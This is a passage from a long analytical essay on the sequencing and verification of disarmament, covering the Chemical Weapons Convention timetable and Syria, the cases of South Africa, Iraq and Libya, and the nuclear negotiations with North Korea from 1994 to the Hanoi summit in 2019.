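Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a separate agreement in June 1990, as History recounts in *Superpowers to destroy chemical weapons*. They agreed to stop production, cut their stocks by 80 per cent and let inspectors from both countries watch. Each country would have kept 5,000 tons after 2002. They also agreed to propose a conference in the future treaty's eighth year to decide whether enough states had joined for the two countries to destroy the rest. The 1990 agreement never took effect.

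On May 13, 1991, Bush dropped the 2 per cent condition and promised to destroy the whole American stock within ten years of the treaty taking effect. He also gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the treaty was in force. The United States and its allies had just defeated Iraq, which had chemical weapons, without using any themselves. That probably made a small reserve seem less valuable.

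Negotiators found another way to encourage states to join, by restricting trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Even so, Egypt and North Korea had not joined by 2025, so under Bush's original plan the United States could have kept the last 2 per cent of its chemical weapons at least until then.

### The ten-year timetable

The percentages below apply to the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin and mustard gas, and the weapons that contain them.

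| Deadline | Destruction | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| May 29, 1997 (30 days) | None required | States declare their stocks, storage sites and production plants; inspectors begin checking them |
| April 29, 1999 (2 years) | States finish testing their first destruction plant and begin | Inspectors watch each plant at work; states submit yearly plans and reports |
| April 29, 2000 (3 years) | 1 per cent | The same |
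| April 29, 2002 (5 years) | 20 per cent, plus all less dangerous chemicals and unfilled munitions | The same |
| April 29, 2004 (7 years) | 45 per cent | The same |
| April 29, 2007 (10 years) | 100 per cent | States certify that they have finished |

The Convention required states to declare all their chemical weapons before destroying much of their stocks. Disclosing storage sites had been contentious because an enemy could target them. Western governments wanted the locations declared within 30 days, while the Soviet bloc wanted to wait until just before destruction. The Soviet Union gave way in 1986 and 1987, leaving France as the only country that officially disagreed. The United States had already told the Geneva conference where its stocks were.

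Under the verification annex published by the OPCW, a state could move its declared weapons out of storage only to destroy them. Inspectors could visit the storage sites in the meantime. A state that changed its mind in the sixth year would still have had most of its weapons, but it could hardly have taken them back without others noticing.

The schedule began with 1 per cent partly because countries had to build and test destruction plants, and inspectors had to learn how to monitor them. It also let states keep nearly all their weapons until they had seen inspection work.

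The slow start eased the French worry too. The country with 1,500 tons would still have 1,200 after five years, compared with about 667 if it destroyed a ninth of its original stockpile each year from the start. But its rival would have 24,000 tons, still twenty times as much.

More than half the destruction was due in the last three years. Because this last concession was the largest, it was also the most tempting to withhold, so the timetable depended on states having other reasons to finish.

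### Ten and sixteen years late

Russia missed the first deadline. It had not begun large-scale destruction by April 2000, and reached 1 per cent only in 2003. The United States met the 20 per cent deadline but missed the one for 45 per cent. The treaty allowed states to extend the final deadline by up to five years, to April 2012, but both countries missed that date too. The other members let them continue under closer reporting. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023. By then, the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stock that its 193 members had declared since 1997, according to UN News' *Syria* (2025).

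The delays came mostly from the cost and difficulty of the work. In the United States, people living near the depots also opposed burning the weapons there. Neither government used the other's delay as a reason to stop.

This is weaker evidence for the timetable than it may seem, because the United States already wanted to get rid of most of its stock. Bernauer notes that Congress had passed a law requiring most of the older American weapons to be destroyed by 1997, with or without a treaty. The US government had planned to replace some of them with newer ones but gave up that programme. A state that valued its remaining weapons more might have responded to a rival's missed deadline by keeping them.

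### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, after a suspected chemical attack near Damascus that, by an American estimate, killed more than 1,000 people. The United States had threatened air strikes. Washington and Moscow agreed on a timetable of months instead of years, and by the middle of 2014 ships had taken the declared chemicals out of the country for destruction. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

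The destruction was real, but Bashar al-Assad's government had not declared everything. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* reports that the government also tried to mislead inspectors. Inspections limited to watching destruction, as Khrushchev had wanted, would have produced a similar result. The convention gave inspectors more authority than that, but they still had to rely heavily on a hostile government for documents and access.

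OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) shows that 19 of the 26 gaps and discrepancies the organization had reported since 2014 remained open in May 2026. In July 2020, the Council had given Syria 90 days to correct its declaration. Syria did nothing, and the members suspended its voting rights in April 2021.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others. Its teams had visited more than 20 places by May 2026 and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. They also received boxes of documents and interviewed former weapons experts. At one location near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

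Inspectors and the new government now had to decide how much to destroy before they had found everything. In October 2025 the Council allowed faster on-site destruction in exceptional cases. Leaving old munitions risks accidents and theft, but destroying them too quickly could erase evidence of who used chemical weapons. The OPCW therefore wanted each destruction plan to preserve that evidence.

The rules for restoring Syria's voting rights also changed. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete every correction before regaining its rights. In November 2025 the members let the Council decide based on progress instead, and the Council restored the rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Less than two months earlier, the OPCW had reported that Syria had not completed any of the required measures. The members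 had good reason to be flexible, since the new government was cooperating and might need years to trace its predecessor's programme. A government that had hidden the weapons itself would have a much weaker claim to the same treatment.

By September 2026 Syria had declared another production facility and two storage sites, and inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to ThePrint. These were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014. In November the government announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), a state news agency report.

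A lack of money may now limit the work more than a lack of access. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and might have to pause destroying chemical weapons in Syria. Koblentz (2026) wrote in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

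### Can an unused right of inspection deter?

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 29 years. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory". Successful deterrence cannot fully explain the lack of requests, because Assad's government in Syria hid weapons for more than a decade while any other member could have asked for an inspection.

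Governments have reasons not to request an inspection even when they suspect a violation. A request may expose an intelligence source, and if inspectors visit the wrong building, the accused state can claim that it was cleared. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. Bernauer reported that many observers considered this possibility the strongest deterrent to abusive requests, but it can discourage justified ones too. The United States has accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba has made accusations about the American base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither country has requested an inspection.

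How much challenge inspections deter a potential cheat depends on how likely a request seems. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone will ask to inspect its secret plant, and an even chance that inspectors will then find it. Over ten years, its risk of exposure is about 22 per cent. If it concludes from years of disuse that the annual chance of a request is only 1 per cent, the ten-year risk falls to about 5 per cent.

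The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* argued that inspectors could not catch a determined cheat, because many of the chemicals used to make weapons also go into fertilisers and pesticides. That is too strong, since inspectors can also look for traces of the weapons themselves. But a cheat with a small programme and a day to prepare for an inspection would have a fair chance of escaping detection.

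The right to request a challenge inspection probably still discourages large programmes, which need many workers and leave more traces, especially in countries that care about their reputation and chemical trade. It would be a stronger deterrent if states used it occasionally. Negotiators discussed giving each party a quota of requests, like the INF Treaty's annual quota of short-notice visits. A visit under a quota need not imply an accusation, but the convention requires a state to name a suspected violation, so even a well-founded request starts a diplomatic quarrel.

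Governments still choose milder methods than challenge inspections. In November 2026 some members asked Sudan to explain reports that it had secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons and tested chlorine bombs, and the OPCW offered technical help to investigate the reports, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). If Sudan's answers do not satisfy these members, any of them can request a challenge inspection.

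## South Africa, Iraq and Libya: giving up weapons before or without full inspection

South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs before any inspector came, a different order from the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iraq secretly destroyed many weapons while inspectors were already in the country, and Libya handed over its nuclear equipment after only a brief inspection. Inspectors eventually accepted South Africa's account. Iraq's claim that it had no banned weapons left was also true, but the United States did not believe it and invaded in 2003.

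### South Africa: checking bombs that no longer existed

South Africa completed six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, traced the programme to South Africa's isolation and its fear of Soviet-backed forces in Angola, where Cuba had as many as 50,000 soldiers. That threat was fading when F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. De Klerk wanted South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Stumpf chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling.

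| Date | Disarmament | Disclosure and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| February 1990 | The plant making bomb fuel closes; de Klerk orders the bombs dismantled | None |
| July 1990 to June 1991 | Technicians take the bombs apart | A retired academic audits the work for the president, in secret |
| July 1991 | South Africa joins the treaty | None yet |
| September to November 1991 | The last bomb fuel returns to the Atomic Energy Corporation | South Africa declares its nuclear material; international inspectors arrive |
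| March 1993 | Already complete | De Klerk reveals the programme and opens its sites |
| September 1993 | Already complete | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepts South Africa's account |

The treaty required South Africa to declare its nuclear material, but not bombs it had already taken apart. The government apparently feared that an earlier announcement would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. The 1991 declaration still raised suspicion, because it included a large stock of highly enriched uranium that South Africa had never reported. Inspectors had to work out whether this was all the bomb fuel South Africa had made.

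Inspectors calculated a material balance. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form used in bombs. An enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235 in its product and leaves depleted uranium as waste, but it cannot create any. The amount of uranium-235 entering the plant must therefore equal the amount in the product and the waste, plus any losses. If inspectors find less than entered the plant, the government may be hiding some, or the measurements may be wrong.

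The main problem was the waste, which filled more than 270 cylinders and held far more uranium-235 than the bomb fuel did. Because it had little value, the operators had never measured it precisely. If it held 2,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and inspectors could measure that only to within 5 per cent, the error could be as much as 100 kilograms, enough for about two South African bombs. Each bomb contained an estimated 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*.

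The balance showed an apparent discrepancy. The IAEA reported in 1993 that inspectors then examined thousands of operating records to estimate how much the plant could have produced. For example, a chemical accident stopped the plant in August 1979, and it produced no more highly enriched uranium until July 1981. Each documented stoppage reduced the amount that the government could have hidden. The records survived only because the operators broke their own rules and kept 15 years of them, according to a recollection published by PNNL, an American national laboratory.

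The IAEA concluded that it could reasonably regard the balance as consistent with the uranium that had entered the plant. This meant inspectors had found no sign of missing bomb fuel, although they could not rule out a small hidden amount.

The bombs themselves were harder to check, because South Africa had destroyed most of the weapon records. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) describes investigating them when he was the only weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff. He had to rely on indirect evidence, and South Africa would not discuss its foreign suppliers or the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs. As far as he could tell, South Africa's declarations were true.

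Some doubts lasted much longer. The African National Congress, which came to power in 1994, was suspicious of de Klerk's announcement, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) noted that South Africa did not publish the exact size of its uranium stock. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for. The agency also lost many of its inspection files and shredded some that it later found, so its work is hard to recheck.

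Forden (2022), in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, argued that irreversible disarmament requires both verification and something to stop a country from rearming. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under inspection, so it stayed disarmed mainly because it no longer wanted the bomb.

### Iraq: the order in Resolution 687

In early 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. The Security Council then made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687, adopted that April, set out this order:

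1. Iraq declares its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. The first declaration is due within 15 days.
2. Inspectors from the new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), or from the IAEA for nuclear matters, check what Iraq has declared.
3. The banned items are destroyed, removed or made harmless under international supervision.
4. The Council lifts sanctions once it agrees that Iraq has complied.

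The resolution imposed Baruch's order of obligations on a defeated country. Iraq had to disclose and disarm before it received anything, and the United States could use its veto to keep the sanctions in place. The resolution also put the burden of proof on Iraq, as the Arms Control Association points out.

On April 18 Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denied having a biological weapons programme, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. It had concealed another 85 missiles and more than 130 warheads. In late June, as inspectors tried to intercept hidden equipment, the government decided to destroy banned items in secret. It destroyed them that July, and later said it had not fully documented the destruction.

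By destroying the weapons in secret, Iraq avoided admitting that its declaration was false, but it also removed the best evidence that it had disarmed. UNSCOM later had to dig up fragments and compare them with Iraq's account. The table lists some of the gaps that remained in January 1999, according to the UNSCOM report in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999).

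| Item | Iraq's account | What UNSCOM found |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional missile warheads | Iraq destroyed them all | No remains of about 50 |
| Missile propellant | Iraq destroyed more than 500 tonnes | No inventory or other documents |
| Biological warheads | Iraq destroyed 15 at the same time | Physical evidence that it had kept some for longer |
| R-400 aerial bombs | Iraq destroyed more than 1,000 | About 500 that it could not account for, because of how Iraq had destroyed them |
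| Mustard gas shells | Iraq lost 550, and their contents would have decayed | No trace of the 550; a dozen other shells still held mustard of at least 94 per cent purity |

Iraq's earlier lies made these gaps look worse. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and a former head of the nuclear weapons effort, defected to Jordan. Iraq then released a large collection of documents. UNSCOM realised that Iraq had misled it for four years, and had to revise favourable conclusions it had already sent to the Security Council. Iraq kept coaching witnesses in a false story about missile launchers until August 1997, according to an UNSCOM account held by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

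In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned items or declare that it had disarmed. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled most of the information. It was sensible to put the burden of proof on Iraq, but a government that had destroyed both its weapons and its records could not meet it. UNSCOM believed that records still existed, since Iraq had previously produced papers after claiming they were gone.

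The inspectors also destroyed evidence. They feared that their mission might end early, so they blew up buildings and broke up centrifuges, which enrich uranium, before studying them fully. When they later asked about one building, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was if they had blown it up.

### Spies, palaces and the fear of a coup

Iraq's leaders also had a reason to obstruct inspectors that was unrelated to hidden weapons. The United States was trying to help Saddam's domestic opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on a 2018 study by Koblentz, write that the CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Kelley writes that UNSCOM let some missile inspectors plant sensing devices unrelated to their mandate, which damaged UNSCOM's reputation "beyond repair".

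American intelligence had also made the inspections more effective. In September 1991 it led inspectors to two office buildings, where they seized reports describing the nuclear weapons programme. But Iraqi officials could not easily know whether an American inspector had come to find weapons or to help remove the government.

The conflict was sharpest at Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The security office both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so an inspector who questioned its staff about missiles might also learn how to get past his bodyguards. According to Koblentz's evidence, almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

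This explanation fits the disputes of the late 1990s better than the earlier ones, because until 1995 Iraq was also hiding a biological weapons programme and documents on its nuclear work.

American officials mostly took obstruction as a sign of guilt, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be protecting the regime. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes how analysts came to assume that Iraq lied because it had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman found that American intelligence judgements in 1997, 1999 and 2002 rested almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq had successfully hidden weapons before, the lack of direct evidence did not reassure anyone.

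Another theory is that Saddam stayed vague about Iraq's weapons to frighten Iran. Kelley rejects it because in 2002 and 2003 Iraq insisted that all its nuclear work had stopped and helped inspectors confirm this. The Foreign Service Journal suggests that Saddam thought Washington must already know the truth.

### Whether inspection could have satisfied Washington

After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to search the country. According to Coe and Vaynman, the group found that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Kelley writes that the group confirmed nearly all of the nuclear inspectors' findings. Sanctions and inspections had therefore worked, but ending both would have been risky because Iraq still had people who knew how to make the weapons.

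Coe and Vaynman argue that sufficiently intrusive permanent inspections could have satisfied the United States and prevented the war. They cite the Survey Group as proof that such a search was possible. The group did establish the facts, but it worked in an occupied country after Saddam's government had fallen. Saddam could hardly have allowed the same search and expected to stay in power.

The rival view is that no inspection would have been enough, because Washington wanted a different government in Iraq. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the argument that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. This undermined the last step of Resolution 687, since sanctions could remain even if Saddam disarmed completely. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) argued before the invasion that inspections had contained Iraq's weapons, and blamed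 the American policy of regime change for the crisis in the Security Council.

Kelley's account supports this view. He writes that as late as 2003 the United States pressed the nuclear inspectors to say publicly that "unsettled issues" remained, and chose minor issues that the inspectors were unlikely ever to resolve. In early 2003 inspectors searched the records of Iraqi trading companies for suspected nuclear purchases. They found that some aluminium tubes were for rockets and some magnets were for loudspeakers, but the United States still invaded.

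But Kelley's evidence concerns nuclear weapons, while UNSCOM's largest gaps were in chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The rival view is stronger for 2003 than for the early 1990s, when Iraq was hiding weapons work and the United States gave inspectors accurate intelligence. Fuller access in the 1990s might have made the case for war less persuasive, but by 2003 it probably would not have changed the aim of removing Saddam.

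### Libya's quick surrender

Libya had bought parts for thousands of centrifuges from a Pakistani smuggling network. In October 2003 Britain and others intercepted a large shipment of them, and in December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It also revealed that it had drawings of a nuclear bomb, which Western intelligence had not known about. Kelley believes that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, feared his country would be invaded next, after Iraq, and wanted to end sanctions and sell oil freely.

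Two weapons engineers, Kelley and a French colleague, spent about 30 person-days inspecting sites in Libya, compared with roughly 3,000 for nuclear inspections in Iraq between 1991 and 1995. They visited about 20 sites, chosen jointly with their Libyan hosts, which ruled out surprise visits. Other IAEA inspectors checked the nuclear material. The United States removed the centrifuge equipment in 2004. The bomb drawings went into American and British custody, but nobody could establish whether Libya had kept copies.

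Libya took the irreversible steps first, but its rewards soon followed. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. According to Kelley, Libyan cooperation "stopped quickly" once sanctions ended and oil sales resumed. The inspectors never received the government orders and financial records they had requested, apparently because these would have exposed corruption. Holding back part of the reward might have kept Libya cooperating longer, although its small programme left few important questions open.

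### What happened in 2011

In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing Gaddafi's forces during an uprising, and that October rebels captured and killed him. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and North Korea presented the bombing as a warning against giving up a nuclear programme.

The 2003 deal did not protect Gaddafi's government from attack in 2011, but keeping the weapons programme might not have protected it either. Libya had crates of centrifuge parts and a set of drawings, and would probably not have had a working bomb by then. If it had kept trying to build one, it might have been attacked sooner. The bombing was also a response to the uprising rather than a planned follow-up to disarmament.

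Khamenei's warning still contains a reasonable point about the order of obligations. Libya gave up its equipment permanently, while Western governments could reverse their friendlier policy, and did so in less than eight years. A government weighing a similar offer would want protection that lasts as long as its own concessions.

### Records, threats and delay

| | South Africa | Iraq | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
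| **Records** | Detailed for uranium, few for the bombs | Incomplete for the secret destruction | Bomb drawings handed over, government papers withheld |
| **Threat** | Fading before disarmament | American efforts to overthrow the government | Fear of invasion |
| **Who gained from delay** | The government, which could finish before inspectors arrived | Saddam at first; later, American officials who wanted sanctions to continue | Neither side until sanctions ended, then Libya |

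South Africa and Iraq had both destroyed important papers, so missing records do not fully explain why inspectors believed South Africa and doubted Iraq. South Africa had a convincing reason to disarm, and inspectors had not repeatedly caught it lying. It also had little to fear from inspectors, whereas the Iraqi government had to consider whether each visit threatened its survival.

The type of weapon mattered too. Even in Iraq, inspectors could account for nuclear material fairly well, because uranium is measurable and hard to produce. A state can grow new biological agents from a small sample, so a record of what it once made is weak evidence of what it has now. UNSCOM could not draw up any material balance for Iraq's biological weapons.

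Kelley's main advice is to preserve evidence until someone has analysed it thoroughly. A government that wants to disarm before it admits inspectors could film the work, record serial numbers and keep the debris. It could also protect itself against false accusations with a method that French specialists used in Iraq in 2003. They made two identical copies of each computer drive they searched, took one away and left the other with the Iraqis under seal, so that either side could show if the other had altered the files.

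## North Korea: exchanging steps since 1994

South Africa's operating records helped inspectors explain an apparent gap in its uranium accounts, but inspectors who found a gap in North Korea in 1992 never got the chance to explain it. The government had declared that it separated a small amount of plutonium from reactor fuel once, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

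In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs. American intelligence agencies thought the country might already have separated enough for one or two. Washington had to choose between finding out whether it had and stopping further production.

### The 1994 timetable

The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on October 21, 1994, dealt with future production first. North Korea would give up its graphite-moderated reactors, which are well suited to making bomb fuel, in exchange for light-water reactors, which are less so. It would also receive fuel oil until the first new reactor was ready. The table is based on the text in the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994).

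| Deadline | United States | North Korea | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Written assurances already given | Freezes its reactors and its plutonium separation plant | The agency monitors the freeze |
| Three months | Begins oil deliveries, rising to 500,000 tons a year; eases trade barriers | Eases trade barriers | The same |
| Six months | Tries to conclude a reactor supply contract | Freeze continues | Routine inspections resume at other sites once the contract exists |
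| "Significant portion" of the new reactors complete | Holds back key nuclear components | Opens fully to the agency | The agency checks North Korea's account of all its nuclear material |
| Target date of 2003 | Completes the new reactors | Completes dismantling of the old ones | Normal treaty inspections |

North Korea moved first, but it risked little, because it could restart a frozen reactor. It also had *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, in which Clinton (1994) promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the new reactors' financing and construction. But he could not spend money without Congress, whose role the Congressional Research Service called critical in *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*. Republicans won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of them disliked the deal.

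By postponing the full accounting, the United States obtained an immediate halt. The fuel rods stayed in storage under the agency's monitoring, and North Korea stopped building two larger reactors that could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. In return, the United States accepted several years of uncertainty about whether North Korea had one or two bombs. North Korea kept that uncertainty as a deterrent, since an attacker could not rule out that it had a weapon.

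The Framework left two problems for later. The rods remained in North Korea, so the government could separate their plutonium if the deal collapsed. The freeze also covered only the graphite reactors and related plants. North Korea had separately promised South Korea that it would not enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb, but inspectors watching a sealed reactor could not tell whether it was doing so elsewhere.

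### The collapse from 2002

The reactor project ran years late. Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002, a few months before the target year for completion. The agency expected its accounting to take three or four years, so President George W. Bush's administration wanted that work to begin at once. North Korea answered, correctly, that the agreement did not yet require it. But the American request also had a practical reason, because if the accounting began only when the reactors were well advanced, the builders might have to wait years for permission to install the nuclear parts.

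In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted officials in Pyongyang with evidence of a secret uranium enrichment programme. Kelly's delegation reported that the officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The United States and its partners suspended the oil shipments in November. North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras in December, expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It restarted the reactor and separated the plutonium in the stored rods.

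Each government said the other had defaulted first. North Korea complained that the reactors were late and that sanctions were being lifted slowly. It could also point out that the Framework promised formal assurances against American nuclear attack, while a leaked American review of January 2002 listed North Korea among possible nuclear targets, according to *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Washington held that secret enrichment had broken the bargain well before then. North Korea showed an enrichment plant to visiting American scholars in 2010, which makes the accusation credible but does not prove how far the work had gone by 2002.

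### "Action for action"

China hosted new talks from August 2003 with both Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. North Korea wanted the two sides to move at the same time, while Washington had been demanding that North Korea dismantle its programme first. By the third round, in June 2004, the chairman's statement referred to a step-by-step process of "words for words" and "action for action".

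In the joint statement of the Six-Party Talks (2005), North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes, and the United States affirmed that it did not intend to attack North Korea. The parties would carry this out in phases, on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". They left the actions themselves until November, when they would discuss "the sequence of events", in the State Department's words (reproduced in Arms Control Wonk, 2005).

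The principle did not specify how much one action was worth in terms of another. The parties also agreed to discuss a light-water reactor for North Korea "at an appropriate time". The next day North Korea announced that it would not disarm until it had the reactor, while Washington wanted it to disarm before they discussed the reactor.

### Twenty-five million dollars in Macau

A few days before the joint statement, the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a money-laundering concern. The bank froze North Korea's accounts, which held about $25 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. backs release of N. Korea funds*, North Korea then refused to take part in nuclear talks for more than a year. It tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

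The parties finally agreed on a sequence in February 2007. The Six-Party Talks' *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007) gave North Korea 60 days to shut down and seal Yongbyon and readmit the agency's inspectors. A first shipment of 50,000 tons of fuel oil would begin within the same 60 days. In the next phase, North Korea would receive up to 950,000 tons more in return for a complete declaration and the disabling of all its nuclear facilities. These were small, visible exchanges of the kind Schelling had recommended.

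This text did not cover the bank dispute, which the United States had separately promised to settle within 30 days. In April the State Department announced that the bank had "un-blocked" the accounts and that the matter was closed. North Korea replied that it was still waiting for the money, and it kept the reactor running past the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Reactor Shutdown Looms* recounts that the funds eventually reached a Russian bank through the US Federal Reserve and Russia's central bank. North Korea acknowledged the transfer on June 25 and shut down Yongbyon in July, three months late.

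North Korea set a reasonable test by insisting that the money arrive, though the sum was small compared with the value of a million tons of oil. Other banks had cut their dealings with North Korea after the Treasury's announcement, so the account was of little use unless a bank would help transfer the money out. Khamenei made the same demand in 2021, when he wanted sanctions lifted "in practice". The two governments could have avoided the delay by agreeing in February that the American step would be complete when the money arrived.

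### The dispute over samples

The Six-Party Talks' *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007) gave North Korea until December 31 to disable three plants at Yongbyon and submit "a complete and correct declaration" of its nuclear programmes. The United States would begin removing North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism "in parallel". Disabling meant damaging or removing equipment so that a restart would take months instead of days.

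North Korea handed over about 18,000 pages of Yongbyon's operating records in May 2008 and its declaration on June 26, almost six months late. President Bush told Congress that day that he intended to take North Korea off the terrorism list, but he first wanted its cooperation on rules for verifying the declaration, according to *North Korea Off Terror List* (2008).

That condition was new. The U.S. State Department had explained in October 2007 that removal would depend on the declaration and the disabling. North Korea could therefore say that it had done its part and Washington had then demanded more. The United States answered that nobody could call a declaration "correct" without checking it. Both arguments follow from the text, which required a correct declaration but did not specify who would judge it or how.

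In August North Korea began to undo the disabling. American negotiators went to Pyongyang in October and came back with an understanding. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S.-North Korea Understandings on Verification* (2008), it allowed sampling and gave experts access to all declared sites, but to undeclared sites only "based on mutual consent". Washington removed North Korea from the terrorism list on October 11, and the disabling resumed.

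On November 13 North Korea denied having agreed to sampling. It said inspectors could only visit sites, read documents and interview technicians, and only after the promised energy aid had arrived. In *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling*, Crail pointed out that the October deal had written and spoken parts, and that the denial referred only to the written part. The United States had given up its main incentive in exchange for a promise that North Korea may have made only orally.

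Sampling mattered because traces in nuclear waste and reactor parts show how the plant ran, even if its documents are forged. North Korea had declared about 37 kilograms of plutonium, and an American estimate put the total at up to 50. The difference could be enough for about two bombs, at six kilograms each. North Korea knew that sampling could reveal undeclared plutonium production because samples had exposed its false account in 1992.

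North Korea and the other countries also quarrelled over fuel deliveries. By late November the other countries had supplied about 550,000 of the million tons, or 55 per cent. North Korea had removed about 5,000 of the 8,000 rods then in the reactor, or 63 per cent, and it slowed its pace from 30 rods a day to 15. At that rate, the remaining 3,000 would take 200 days instead of 100. North Korea was matching its steps to the deliveries, largely in keeping with the principle.

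The December round in Beijing ended without written rules for verification. North Korea launched a rocket in April 2009. After the Security Council condemned the launch, North Korea quit the talks and expelled the inspectors again. It tested a second bomb in May.

### Hanoi, 2019

President Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore in June 2018 and in Hanoi on February 27 and 28, 2019. The Hanoi meeting ended early, without an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *The February 2019 Trump-Kim Hanoi Summit* reports that both governments blamed differences over "the scope and sequencing of concessions".

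According to CNN's *North Korea asked for only a partial lifting of sanctions* (2019), Foreign Minister Ri Yong Ho said North Korea had offered to permanently dismantle Yongbyon's plutonium and uranium production plants, with American experts watching, and to make its halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests permanent. In return, he said, it wanted relief from the parts of five United Nations sanctions resolutions that hurt civilians. Trump said Kim wanted sanctions lifted "in their entirety".

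These accounts differ less than they seem to. Ri counted only five of eleven resolutions in North Korea's request for relief, but those five accounted for nearly all of the sanctions' economic value. They dated from 2016 and 2017 and restricted coal, iron, seafood, textiles and oil, while the earlier ones mostly covered weapons technology and luxury goods. In the U.S. State Department's *Special Briefing Peninsula Hotel* (2019), a senior official valued the request at "many, many billions of dollars".

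Yongbyon was harder to value. The official described it as a three-square-mile site with more than 300 facilities, and said the North Koreans "struggled" to define which ones they were offering. American intelligence also believed there were enrichment plants elsewhere. If North Korea could make material for ten bombs a year and Yongbyon accounted for nine of them, closing it would nearly end production. If Yongbyon accounted for four, North Korea could still make material for six a year, and would have billions in new export earnings to spend on centrifuges. Only a full declaration and inspections could have shown Yongbyon's actual share, and North Korea was not offering those.

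The relief would also have been hard to reverse, because once the Security Council lifted its sanctions, China or Russia could veto their return. Smaller exchanges might have reduced this risk. For example, the Council had cut North Korea's permitted imports of refined oil from 2 million barrels a year to 500,000, and it could have restored the higher limit for one year at a time while inspectors worked at Yongbyon. Before the summit, the American envoy, Stephen Biegun, had suggested step-by-step relief. But the Arms Control Association's *Hanoi Summit Ends Abruptly* (2019) reports that Trump urged Kim at Hanoi to "go all in", and that his national security adviser, John Bolton, said afterwards that the president would not accept an "action for action kind of arrangement".

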